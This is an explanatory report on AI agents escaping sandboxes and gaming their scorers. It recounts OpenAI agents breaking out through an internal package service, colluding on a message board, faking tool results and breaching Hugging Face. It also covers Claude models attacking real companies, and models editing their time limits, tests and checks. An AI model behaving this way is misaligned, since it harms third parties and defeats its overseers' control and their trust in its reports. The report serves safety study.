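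These totals exclude another 69 flags that Mythos Preview captured, and another 90 that GPT-5.5 captured, by using a flaw other than the one supplied. Sometimes the model had found a more useful flaw nearby. In rarer cases it rejected the supplied flaw as useless and searched for a new one. An operator who has blocked the usual way of exploiting a known flaw may therefore still be exposed.

More time helped here too, at least for the stronger model. With six hours per task, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well past two hours, while Opus 4.6 solved about 15 within the first half hour and then no more. The attempts cost more than those in SandboxEscapeBench's first round, with GPT-5.5 using about $35 of computation per task on average.

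Newer scores are much higher, but they come from OpenAI's own tests. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained for security work, and 25.95% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a score of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

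These figures are safest to compare within a single announcement, because the test conditions must have changed between announcements. GPT-5.5's 120 solved tasks come to 13.4%, about half the score that OpenAI later gave for the same model, and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored below its predecessor's earlier result. The November figures show an improvement of about half from one specialised model to the next.

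OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws and developed working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). An earlier general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, managed 166 with the same harness. Docker's system-call filter would probably stop some of these exploits, as it did for CVE-2022-0185. But the number of published kernel flaws that models can exploit has grown quickly, so delaying patches is more dangerous than it was a year ago. Only approved customers can currently use GPT-6 Cyber.

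### Ability and inclination

All these scores come from models that researchers had told to attack something. The prompt in SandboxEscapeBench describes the work as authorised security testing and permits anything necessary. The scores therefore measure what a model can do when it tries, not how often it would try to escape while working on an ordinary task, such as finding a faster algorithm.

Tests of ability also partly measure willingness, because a model that refuses or gives up gets the same zero as one that lacks the skill. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, refused 23. Companies also add filters that are separate from the model's own behaviour. Wang and colleagues had these switched off for their main tests. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of attempts,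 and it made no real progress in the rest. These filters protect an operator only if the model's provider applies them, so someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines does not have them by default.

OpenAI has tried to measure models' inclination to go outside their authorised scope, using a version of ExploitGym that places tempting targets there. Radar Digital reports that GPT-6 Cyber left these targets alone in 99.93% of cases, and in all cases when it had extra safety instructions. The remaining 0.07%, about seven cases in 10,000, could matter in a search with very many runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the general model behind GPT-6 Cyber, cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider the evidence on whether models detect that they are being tested.

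An attacker could also cause a model to try to escape, even if it would not otherwise do so. Marchand and colleagues point to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or a file. If those instructions tell the agent to escape, it has in effect received the same explicit order that the benchmark gives.

Pressure to finish a task can have a similar effect. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to try to solve the ExploitGym benchmark, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026).

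Sometimes a model needs no skill at escaping, because the boundary is missing. Anthropic reports four incidents in cybersecurity tests where Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

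## What happened when contained AI agents got out?

An early case also began with a configuration mistake. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model used a Docker interface that had been left open. Docker's software had no flaw here, so the case is little evidence of how strong containers are, but it showed that a model may search its surroundings and use an opening its operators have overlooked.

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment that OpenAI had designed to keep them off the internet, then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describe the incident in detail. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the METR report with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety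 group.

### OpenAI's test environment

The models were attempting ExploitGym, the benchmark in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in its own container with no direct internet access. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them reach one internal service, a copy of Artifactory. This JFrog program stores packages and fetches new ones from public registries.

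The agents could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet, so it became part of the trusted computing base for the network boundary. Many runs also used the same Artifactory login, so agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another could all write to the same place.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist with hard problems and collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

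### Warnings in May and June

Agents had been misusing Artifactory for weeks, at first in training runs unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not download. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but wrote a file there in the process. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes there and added their own, using the service as a message board. The shared login let them write to the service, so they did not need to exploit a software flaw.

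By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through a server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets someone make a server send requests for them. A team inside OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around that time, but agents were still using Artifactory for both a month later.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited another flaw, in how Artifactory checked login tokens, to make themselves administrators of the service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that stopping the run was not required.

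OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. It says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. This suggests the responders' findings from June did not reach the people who could have acted on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have prompted a faster response.

The agents kept sending Artifactory so many requests that it went down late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised administrator account, along with code that had been added to the service and could run commands inside it. They took Artifactory offline, reported the token flaw to JFrog and built a fresh copy. They also stopped giving new runs the shared login and restricted the requests that agents could make. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

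### The second breakout

The repairs held for less than two days. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached a public website by exploiting a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) in Artifactory. Later that day, they set up a new message board in the rebuilt service.

The rebuild had erased the old messages but did not undo the research model's training, part of which took place while the first board existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels, and thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them.

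On 9 July, an agent gained root access to the virtual machine around its sandbox, and a second agent independently did the same that night. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, but it got around them through Artifactory, a package service. OpenAI describes no escape from the virtual machine to the computer beneath it, and the agents did not need one because Artifactory already offered a way out.

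| Control that failed | When | Class of flaw | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of agents from one another | May | Shared login and storage, no software flaw | Removed the shared login from new runs on 5 and 6 July |
| Block on internet access | 26 May | Server-side request forgery in Artifactory | Restricted requests to Artifactory on 5 and 6 July |
| Artifactory's access controls | 26 June | Faulty check of login tokens | Blocked the affected functions and told JFrog by 6 July |
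| Block on internet access, after the rebuild | 8 July | Zero-day in Artifactory | Cut agents off from Artifactory on 20 July |
| Container around the agent | 9 July | Not disclosed | Required microVMs from 20 July |
| Artifactory's store of container images | From 9 July | Inconsistent handling of requests (CVE-2026-66384) | Reported the flaw to JFrog |
| Artifactory's access controls, after the rebuild | 13 July | Unsafe processing of package data | Mitigated the flaw on 20 July |
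| Machine running Artifactory | 19 July | Publicly known Linux kernel flaw (CVE-2026-53362) | Began rebuilding the affected systems on 20 July |

OpenAI gives no severity scores for these flaws. It worked with JFrog to reproduce the Artifactory flaws and test patches for them. Five of the eight failures involved flaws in Artifactory, so the environment depended heavily on one program despite nominally having several boundaries.

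### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The next day, agents exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processed user-uploaded datasets. They first read secrets from a production server and later ran commands on one. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single worker process to administrator access across several groups of machines. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

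The agents also used exposed logins for a few accounts on other services. One agent broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open without a password. Agents then used the application as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal said that its own platform was not compromised.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

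OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was for unusual activity on its own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents used the kernel flaw to take over the machine running Artifactory and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In a separate run that day, another internal model regained administrator access to Artifactory using key material that earlier agents had left in its storage.

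On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and connected the two cases. This was twelve days after the agents first got past the rebuilt service, and a week after Hugging Face shut them out.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the system would catch a different kind of attack.

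### How the agents worked together

Of the tens of thousands of agents in these tests, about 1,200 used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files there and found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part.

The board made the agents more capable as a group. One agent's discovery could save hundreds of others the work of repeating it. Agents that were about to run out of computing budget sometimes ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the rest. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. SandboxEscapeBench scores each run separately, so its results are weak evidence of what many agents can do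 when they share discoveries.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but most carried on anyway. One agent declined to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had suggested it complied. METR scanned the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

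Some agents also tampered with the records of their own work. METR found tool results that an agent had faked in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different attempts or different logs, though OpenAI had supplied the transcripts in which METR found the faked results. All the cases METR saw were small tests, and the steps that set up the faking remained visible. An operator should still keep a record of each run where the agent cannot alter it.

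The three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. They could request data but not collect it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They had almost no transcripts from before 7 July, and their remit excluded the earlier training runs, events after 13 July and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where the report notes it.

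The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, since many ran to millions of tokens. METR relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. METR's broad account is probably right, because OpenAI reconstructed the same sequence of events, but its more detailed percentages are less certain.

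### What the agents wanted

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. OpenAI's technical report also describes agents that tried to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. METR concluded that most of the agents were instead looking for information about how the scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated the flags that models must submit. They could produce the right flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second AI model to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned in the intended way. So they looked for ways to fool or alter the scorer, and hoped that private data at Hugging Face would show how it worked.

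OpenAI had not set up that check. According to METR, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack was unnecessary even as a way of cheating.

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When asked for each agent's main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely, and the motives overlap because another agent's transcript could reveal both a solution and how the scorer treated it.

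METR's account is still more convincing because it explains why the agents kept attacking after they had the flags. It also implies that moving the answers out of reach would not have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in.

### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the others. Some of the 198 may just be very hard, but METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's authors that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw.

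The agents in May had also been given tasks they could not complete as intended, because they lacked the files. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when their tasks were harder and when they used more tokens on reasoning. An agent with a large token budget and no legitimate way to succeed has plenty of time to explore its environment.

Agents in code search loops routinely work on tasks that may be unsolvable, since nobody knows in advance whether a faster algorithm or a better construction exists. The pressure on them may be weaker than in ExploitGym, because many searches reward small improvements, whereas an ExploitGym task is either passed or failed. But when a search stops improving, its agent is in a similar position to one working on an ExploitGym task.

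### What OpenAI's usual safeguards might have changed

OpenAI ran these tests without the protections it gives customers. It switched off the filters, used short, generic instructions, and had no second model reviewing risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the standard software and instructions for its coding agent, Codex, could cut the rate at which models compromised systems outside the task to less than 1% of the earlier level. It also found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

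These results come from OpenAI's own experiments, and "could" describes a favourable case. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves a real risk when tens of thousands of agents run at once. If it had cut the attackers from 700 to 7, those seven might still have found a way in. A model built into a custom search loop also does not automatically come with Codex's instructions or its reviewing model.

### An escape outside cybersecurity

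Another OpenAI case, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), involved a model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had no hacking task, and of all these cases, this one is the closest to a code search loop.

The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had instructed it to post the results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, which ask entrants to submit their work publicly on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then submitted the result. Earlier models had given up at this step. OpenAI does not disclose the class or severity of the flaw.

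OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Because of incidents like this, OpenAI paused its internal use of the model, then restored limited access after adding monitoring that could stop a session.

The model left the sandbox because it had read an instruction that required a step the sandbox blocked. Selection for higher scores would not explain this escape, since uploading the result did not raise its score. An agent running a search can therefore try to cross the network boundary even when escaping earns no reward.

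### Internet access left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

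In these tests, the prompt described a simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner had left the internet connection open. Claude did not break a boundary, so a stronger container or a microVM would not have helped.

In the first incident, the partner had given a fictional company the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run, the model eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning, but it continued the attack.

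In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

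In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

All three attacks used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and they went unnoticed for a long time. The earliest of the three dated from April, and Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had detected anything. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by 9 September Anthropic had widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of this kind.

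In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a fault in the models' own behaviour). A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both kinds of failure. The alignment problems it named were motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later view fits the evidence better, because Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that a system was real. Still, a model that has been told it is in a simulation has some reason to doubt signs that it is not.

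Anthropic also searched recent internal tests for escapes and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. At Anthropic, at least, misconfigured boundaries seem to have been a more common problem than broken ones. The search relied on automated monitors, which can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search missed the one in January.

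To study a possible cause, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. They placed it in simulations based partly on the OpenAI incident and on tests by the UK's AISI. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. Another language model generated the results of every action, so the experiment did not test a real sandbox, but it suggests that rewarding harness exploits during training can make a model more likely to try to escape later.

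### Internet access given on purpose

According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled, to learn what they could do in the wrong hands. In a test in late July, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

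Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that some of the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. According to the technical report that Willison quotes, the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

AISI had not tried to keep the agents off the internet, so they did not escape. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI lists its failure to tell the agents explicitly what they must not do online as one possible cause of their behaviour. The test therefore shows how models behaved without a network boundary or a clear instruction.

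About 8% of the runs involved unauthorised action. If runs were independent and that rate held, a batch of 30 would have a 92% chance of including at least one such run. Cyber Daily reports that AISI, whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour, began investigating within an hour of noticing the activity on 28 July. But the activity had started on 25 July, so some of it may have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

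## How have programs cheated their scorers from inside the sandbox?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer worked. Other programs have earned false scores with far less effort and without leaving the sandbox. A harness has to run the candidate program, read its output and usually time it. Each step gives the candidate some influence over its score, however strong the sandbox is.

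Flaws in scoring code rarely get a CVE number or a severity score, because most of this code belongs to a single research project. The size of the false gain in score is a better guide to how serious a flaw is.

### Early exploits from blind evolution

Searches found such flaws well before language models could write code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. One describes GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving their code. Programs that pass more tests have more offspring.

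In one trial, researchers gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order.

Another harness compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when an answer file was missing. Other programs got perfect scores too, so an operator who removed only the program that deleted the files would have kept the other false results.

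In another project, which limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses almost none. In all these cases, the researchers changed the scoring or banned the behaviour, and GenProg eventually produced working repairs.

Selection can favour programs that behave differently during a test, which can look like deception even though the programs don't understand the test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it outpaced its parent. The programs evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's fixed inputs. When Ofria randomised the inputs, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so some of them still passed.

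Lehman and colleagues chose their accounts from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the accounts show what kinds of exploit a search can find, but not how often it finds them.

### Models that edited their own limits and checks

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with 26 more accounts, argues that modern AI models have not solved these problems and can make them worse. One reason is that a language model that can see the scoring code may find a loophole by reading it, while GenProg could find one only by chance.

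The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, writes and runs machine-learning experiments and drafts papers about them. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), when experiments ran past their time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, its code relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until a person intervened. A third run saved a copy of its progress at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

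The relaunching and the storage use were probably ordinary bugs, and resource limits would have contained both. But the system could also edit the code that set the time limit. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the same system, strongly recommends containers, restricted internet access, and limits on storage and processes, but a container does not protect a time limit set in an editable file inside it.

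The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code to improve itself, gamed a check for faked tool use. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment on this common fault, in which a model writes as if it had used a tool, such as a test program, when it had not. The researchers had the software add special markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had faked the tool's output.

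One version of the agent scored highly on this check without solving the problem. It replaced the text markers with another format, which left the check with little to detect. Another line of descent made real progress by improving the logs and removing false reports of tool use. The agent gamed the check more often when the researchers did not hide the checking code from it.

### What happened with the AI CUDA Engineer

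The best-documented cases involve code for graphics processors. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, and it has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system. Faster GPU kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so many groups search for them automatically. A harness usually checks that the candidate's output matches that of a trusted reference program, then calculates

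$$\text{speedup} = \frac{t_{\text{ref}}}{t_{\text{cand}}}$$

where $t_{\text{ref}}$ and $t_{\text{cand}}$ are the running times of the reference and the candidate. A candidate that passes the output check without doing the work has a tiny running time, so it can beat every honest candidate by a wide margin.

Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. The system translates code written for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, and then evolves the result. The company said its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, and up to five times faster than existing CUDA kernels (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run.

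Outside readers then failed to reproduce the speedups. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, credits a Twitter user who examined some of the published kernels. Halfacree reports that by 24 February Sakana had admitted that a memory flaw in its scoring code sometimes let the system skip the correctness check. The company said the system had also exploited flaws in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, made the harness more robust and promised to revise the paper.

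David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, said the real gain was "closer to the 10% to 100% level" in preliminary results, according to a Nikkei Asia report listed in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That would make the kernels 1.1 to 2 times as fast as PyTorch, rather than 10 to 100 times.

Sakana's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports similar findings. An updated system achieved an average speedup of 3.13x on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard benchmark for this work, but the average fell to 1.49x without the tasks that had exploitable flaws. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50x to 120x. A few such results can dominate an average. For example, two false speedups of 100x among 200 tasks would raise the mean by about 1.

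False results can also remain in public archives after a correction. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) had to screen Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels before comparing its own kernels with them. For each of 59 problems, it reviewed the fastest kernel marked correct and moved on to the next if that kernel had gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch.

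### Four ways to fake a fast kernel

Other systems have cheated their scorers too. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists the patterns of reward hacking they had seen most often, which fall into four groups.

| Failure | What the candidate does | What the harness gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Work not done | Includes a GPU kernel but never runs it, or ignores its result | Takes the presence of a kernel as evidence that it did the work |
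| Stale results read as new | Computes nothing, while an earlier correct answer is still in memory | Reads the old answer as the candidate's own |
| Reference solution called | Passes the task to an existing library routine | Checks the answer but not where it came from |
| Timing misled | Does some of the work where or when the timer is not measuring | Records a running time that is too short |

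Which exploits appear depends on what the harness rewards. A candidate that calls the reference program runs at about the reference's speed, so it gains little in a search that rewards only speed. But it can do well in reinforcement learning, where a correct answer alone may earn a reward.

*Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write GPU kernels, explains how models learn to copy the reference implementation. Smaller models often failed to write any correct kernel, so only copies earned a reward, and training strongly reinforced copying. The researchers switched to a more capable model, but it sometimes rewrote only the easy operations and left the hard ones to PyTorch. They then gave no reward to answers that used PyTorch's own operations.

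*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a much stronger model. Some of the model's programs ran a custom kernel and discarded the result, and others contained an optimised section that could never run. Someone who read the code quickly might think the model had done the task.

Programs can produce far larger false speedups by reusing old results or distorting the timing, and both have continued since Sakana's correction. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, describes agents whose code saved its answer during the correctness check and reused it in the timed runs. Other agents wrote code that delayed the calculation until the timer had stopped. In response, the benchmark uses randomised inputs and a stricter evaluation environment.

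Sometimes the task itself allows a trivial answer. One type of KernelBench task applied a function called softmax to a single number, which always gives 1. A program that returns 1 is therefore mathematically correct, although it does none of the work the designers wanted to measure. METR removed 43 tasks for problems such as constant or nearly constant outputs. The Stanford group later repaired most of the faulty tasks and replaced the few it could not repair. It also kept some tasks that resembled real use, even though METR had rejected them.

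Whether returning 1 counts as cheating is debatable. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or which written rules it broke. This definition suits a code search loop, because the operator gets a useless kernel whether or not the model knew it was taking a shortcut.

The Stanford group warns that new exploits appear after each repair and are often harder to detect. It recommends that people carefully inspect any program with a high score, even one that has passed every automated check.

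### How often search produces false gains

Published rates of reward hacking range from less than 1% to more than 80%, largely because researchers count different things.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, studies a setting very close to a code search loop. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint the full study in *SpecBench*. An agent repeatedly edited a program to improve a public score, while the researchers kept a second score private. On 43 GPU tasks, the public score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. On ten programming-contest tasks, the public score came from some of the test cases and the private score from all of them.

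Three models each worked on every task for 100 steps and made three attempts. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score did not. They found reward hacking in 73.8% of the GPU results and 46.8% of the contest results. These totals include runs in which the model reviewed its own search for signs of cheating. The reviews reduced the rate on GPU tasks at some settings but raised it on contest tasks at others. The table shows the rates without reviews.

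| Model | GPU tasks | Contest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |

The models rank in the opposite order in the two columns, so neither set of tasks shows a general tendency to cheat. The contest figures are also imprecise because they come from only ten tasks.

Longer searches made the problem worse. The share of GPU tasks with a better public score exceeded the share with a better private score by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps. Zhao and colleagues suggest that early steps find most of the genuine improvements and later steps increasingly select programs that exploit the public score.

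The study probably overstates deliberate cheating, however. If an operation takes up a fraction $f$ of the total training time and a new kernel makes it $s$ times as fast, the whole run becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

If the operation takes 2% of the run's time and the new kernel is 1.5 times as fast, the whole run speeds up by only about 0.7%, which ordinary timing variation could hide. The study would count this real improvement as reward hacking if the private measurement came out at or below the original speed. Other results were plainly invalid, such as kernels that left out calculations needed for training. The 73.8% figure therefore measures how often gains failed to carry over, and only some of those failures were harness exploits.

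### A case where search preferred the cheat

SpecBench, the main subject of the later paper by Zhao and colleagues, has 30 larger programming tasks. The agent sees tests for individual features, and the researchers keep hidden tests that combine the same features. The measure is the gap

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

One task was to write a C compiler. In a run with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the search first produced a genuine compiler of about 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that compiled nothing but recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers, which Codex had obtained by running an existing compiler. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected it over the genuine compiler because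 it scored higher on the visible tests.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. When Zhao and colleagues inspected programs by hand, they found many more whose features worked separately but not together. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

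A large gap can also arise without cheating. Zhao and colleagues found a gap of 14.5 points when they tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under close human supervision. The compiler handled most valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, because the tests used to develop it contained only valid programs.

### Cheating when honest solutions exist, and when they do not

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives agents many opportunities to cheat on 154 hard programming-contest problems, most of which can be solved honestly. The agent works in a folder that holds the problem, some of the test cases and the program that runs them, and it can read and edit everything there. The researchers keep other test cases hidden, use AI models to look for cheating, and check suspected cases by hand.

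On the 145 problems with clear requirements, cheating was rare. Codex, running GPT-5, wrote test answers directly into its program on one problem. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on three. Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did, but it altered the testing program once.

The other nine problems were ambiguous. In some, the tests accepted only one of several correct answers, and in others they contradicted the problem's description. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but cheating was clearly much more common when an honest solution was likely to fail.

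The results also depend on what the researchers count as reward hacking. Claude Code submitted heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the clear problems. One solved small cases properly and returned 0 for all large ones, because 0 was usually the right answer. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking. Counting it would have raised Claude Code's reward hacking rate from about 2% to about 23%.

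Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by taking tasks from existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. They tell the agent to follow the instructions if the two conflict and not to modify the tests, so it can pass only by cheating.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of software-repair tasks in which researchers had changed one expected answer, and on 54% of those in which they had added a test that contradicted another. It cheated on only 2.9% of contest problems with one changed answer. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote special answers into their code, counted how often the tests had called a function, or changed how Python compared two values.

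Gabor and colleagues point out that some of this behaviour could be desirable elsewhere, since a programmer who finds a wrong test should usually correct it. But the ImpossibleBench instructions forbade it, and an agent in a code search loop shouldn't decide which tests are valid.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on how often models cheated. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% when the prompt included an instruction to stop and report faulty tests. The same change reduced o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. On software-repair tasks with contradictory tests, allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average rate from 33% to 38%. A code search loop gives this kind of feedback thousands of times.

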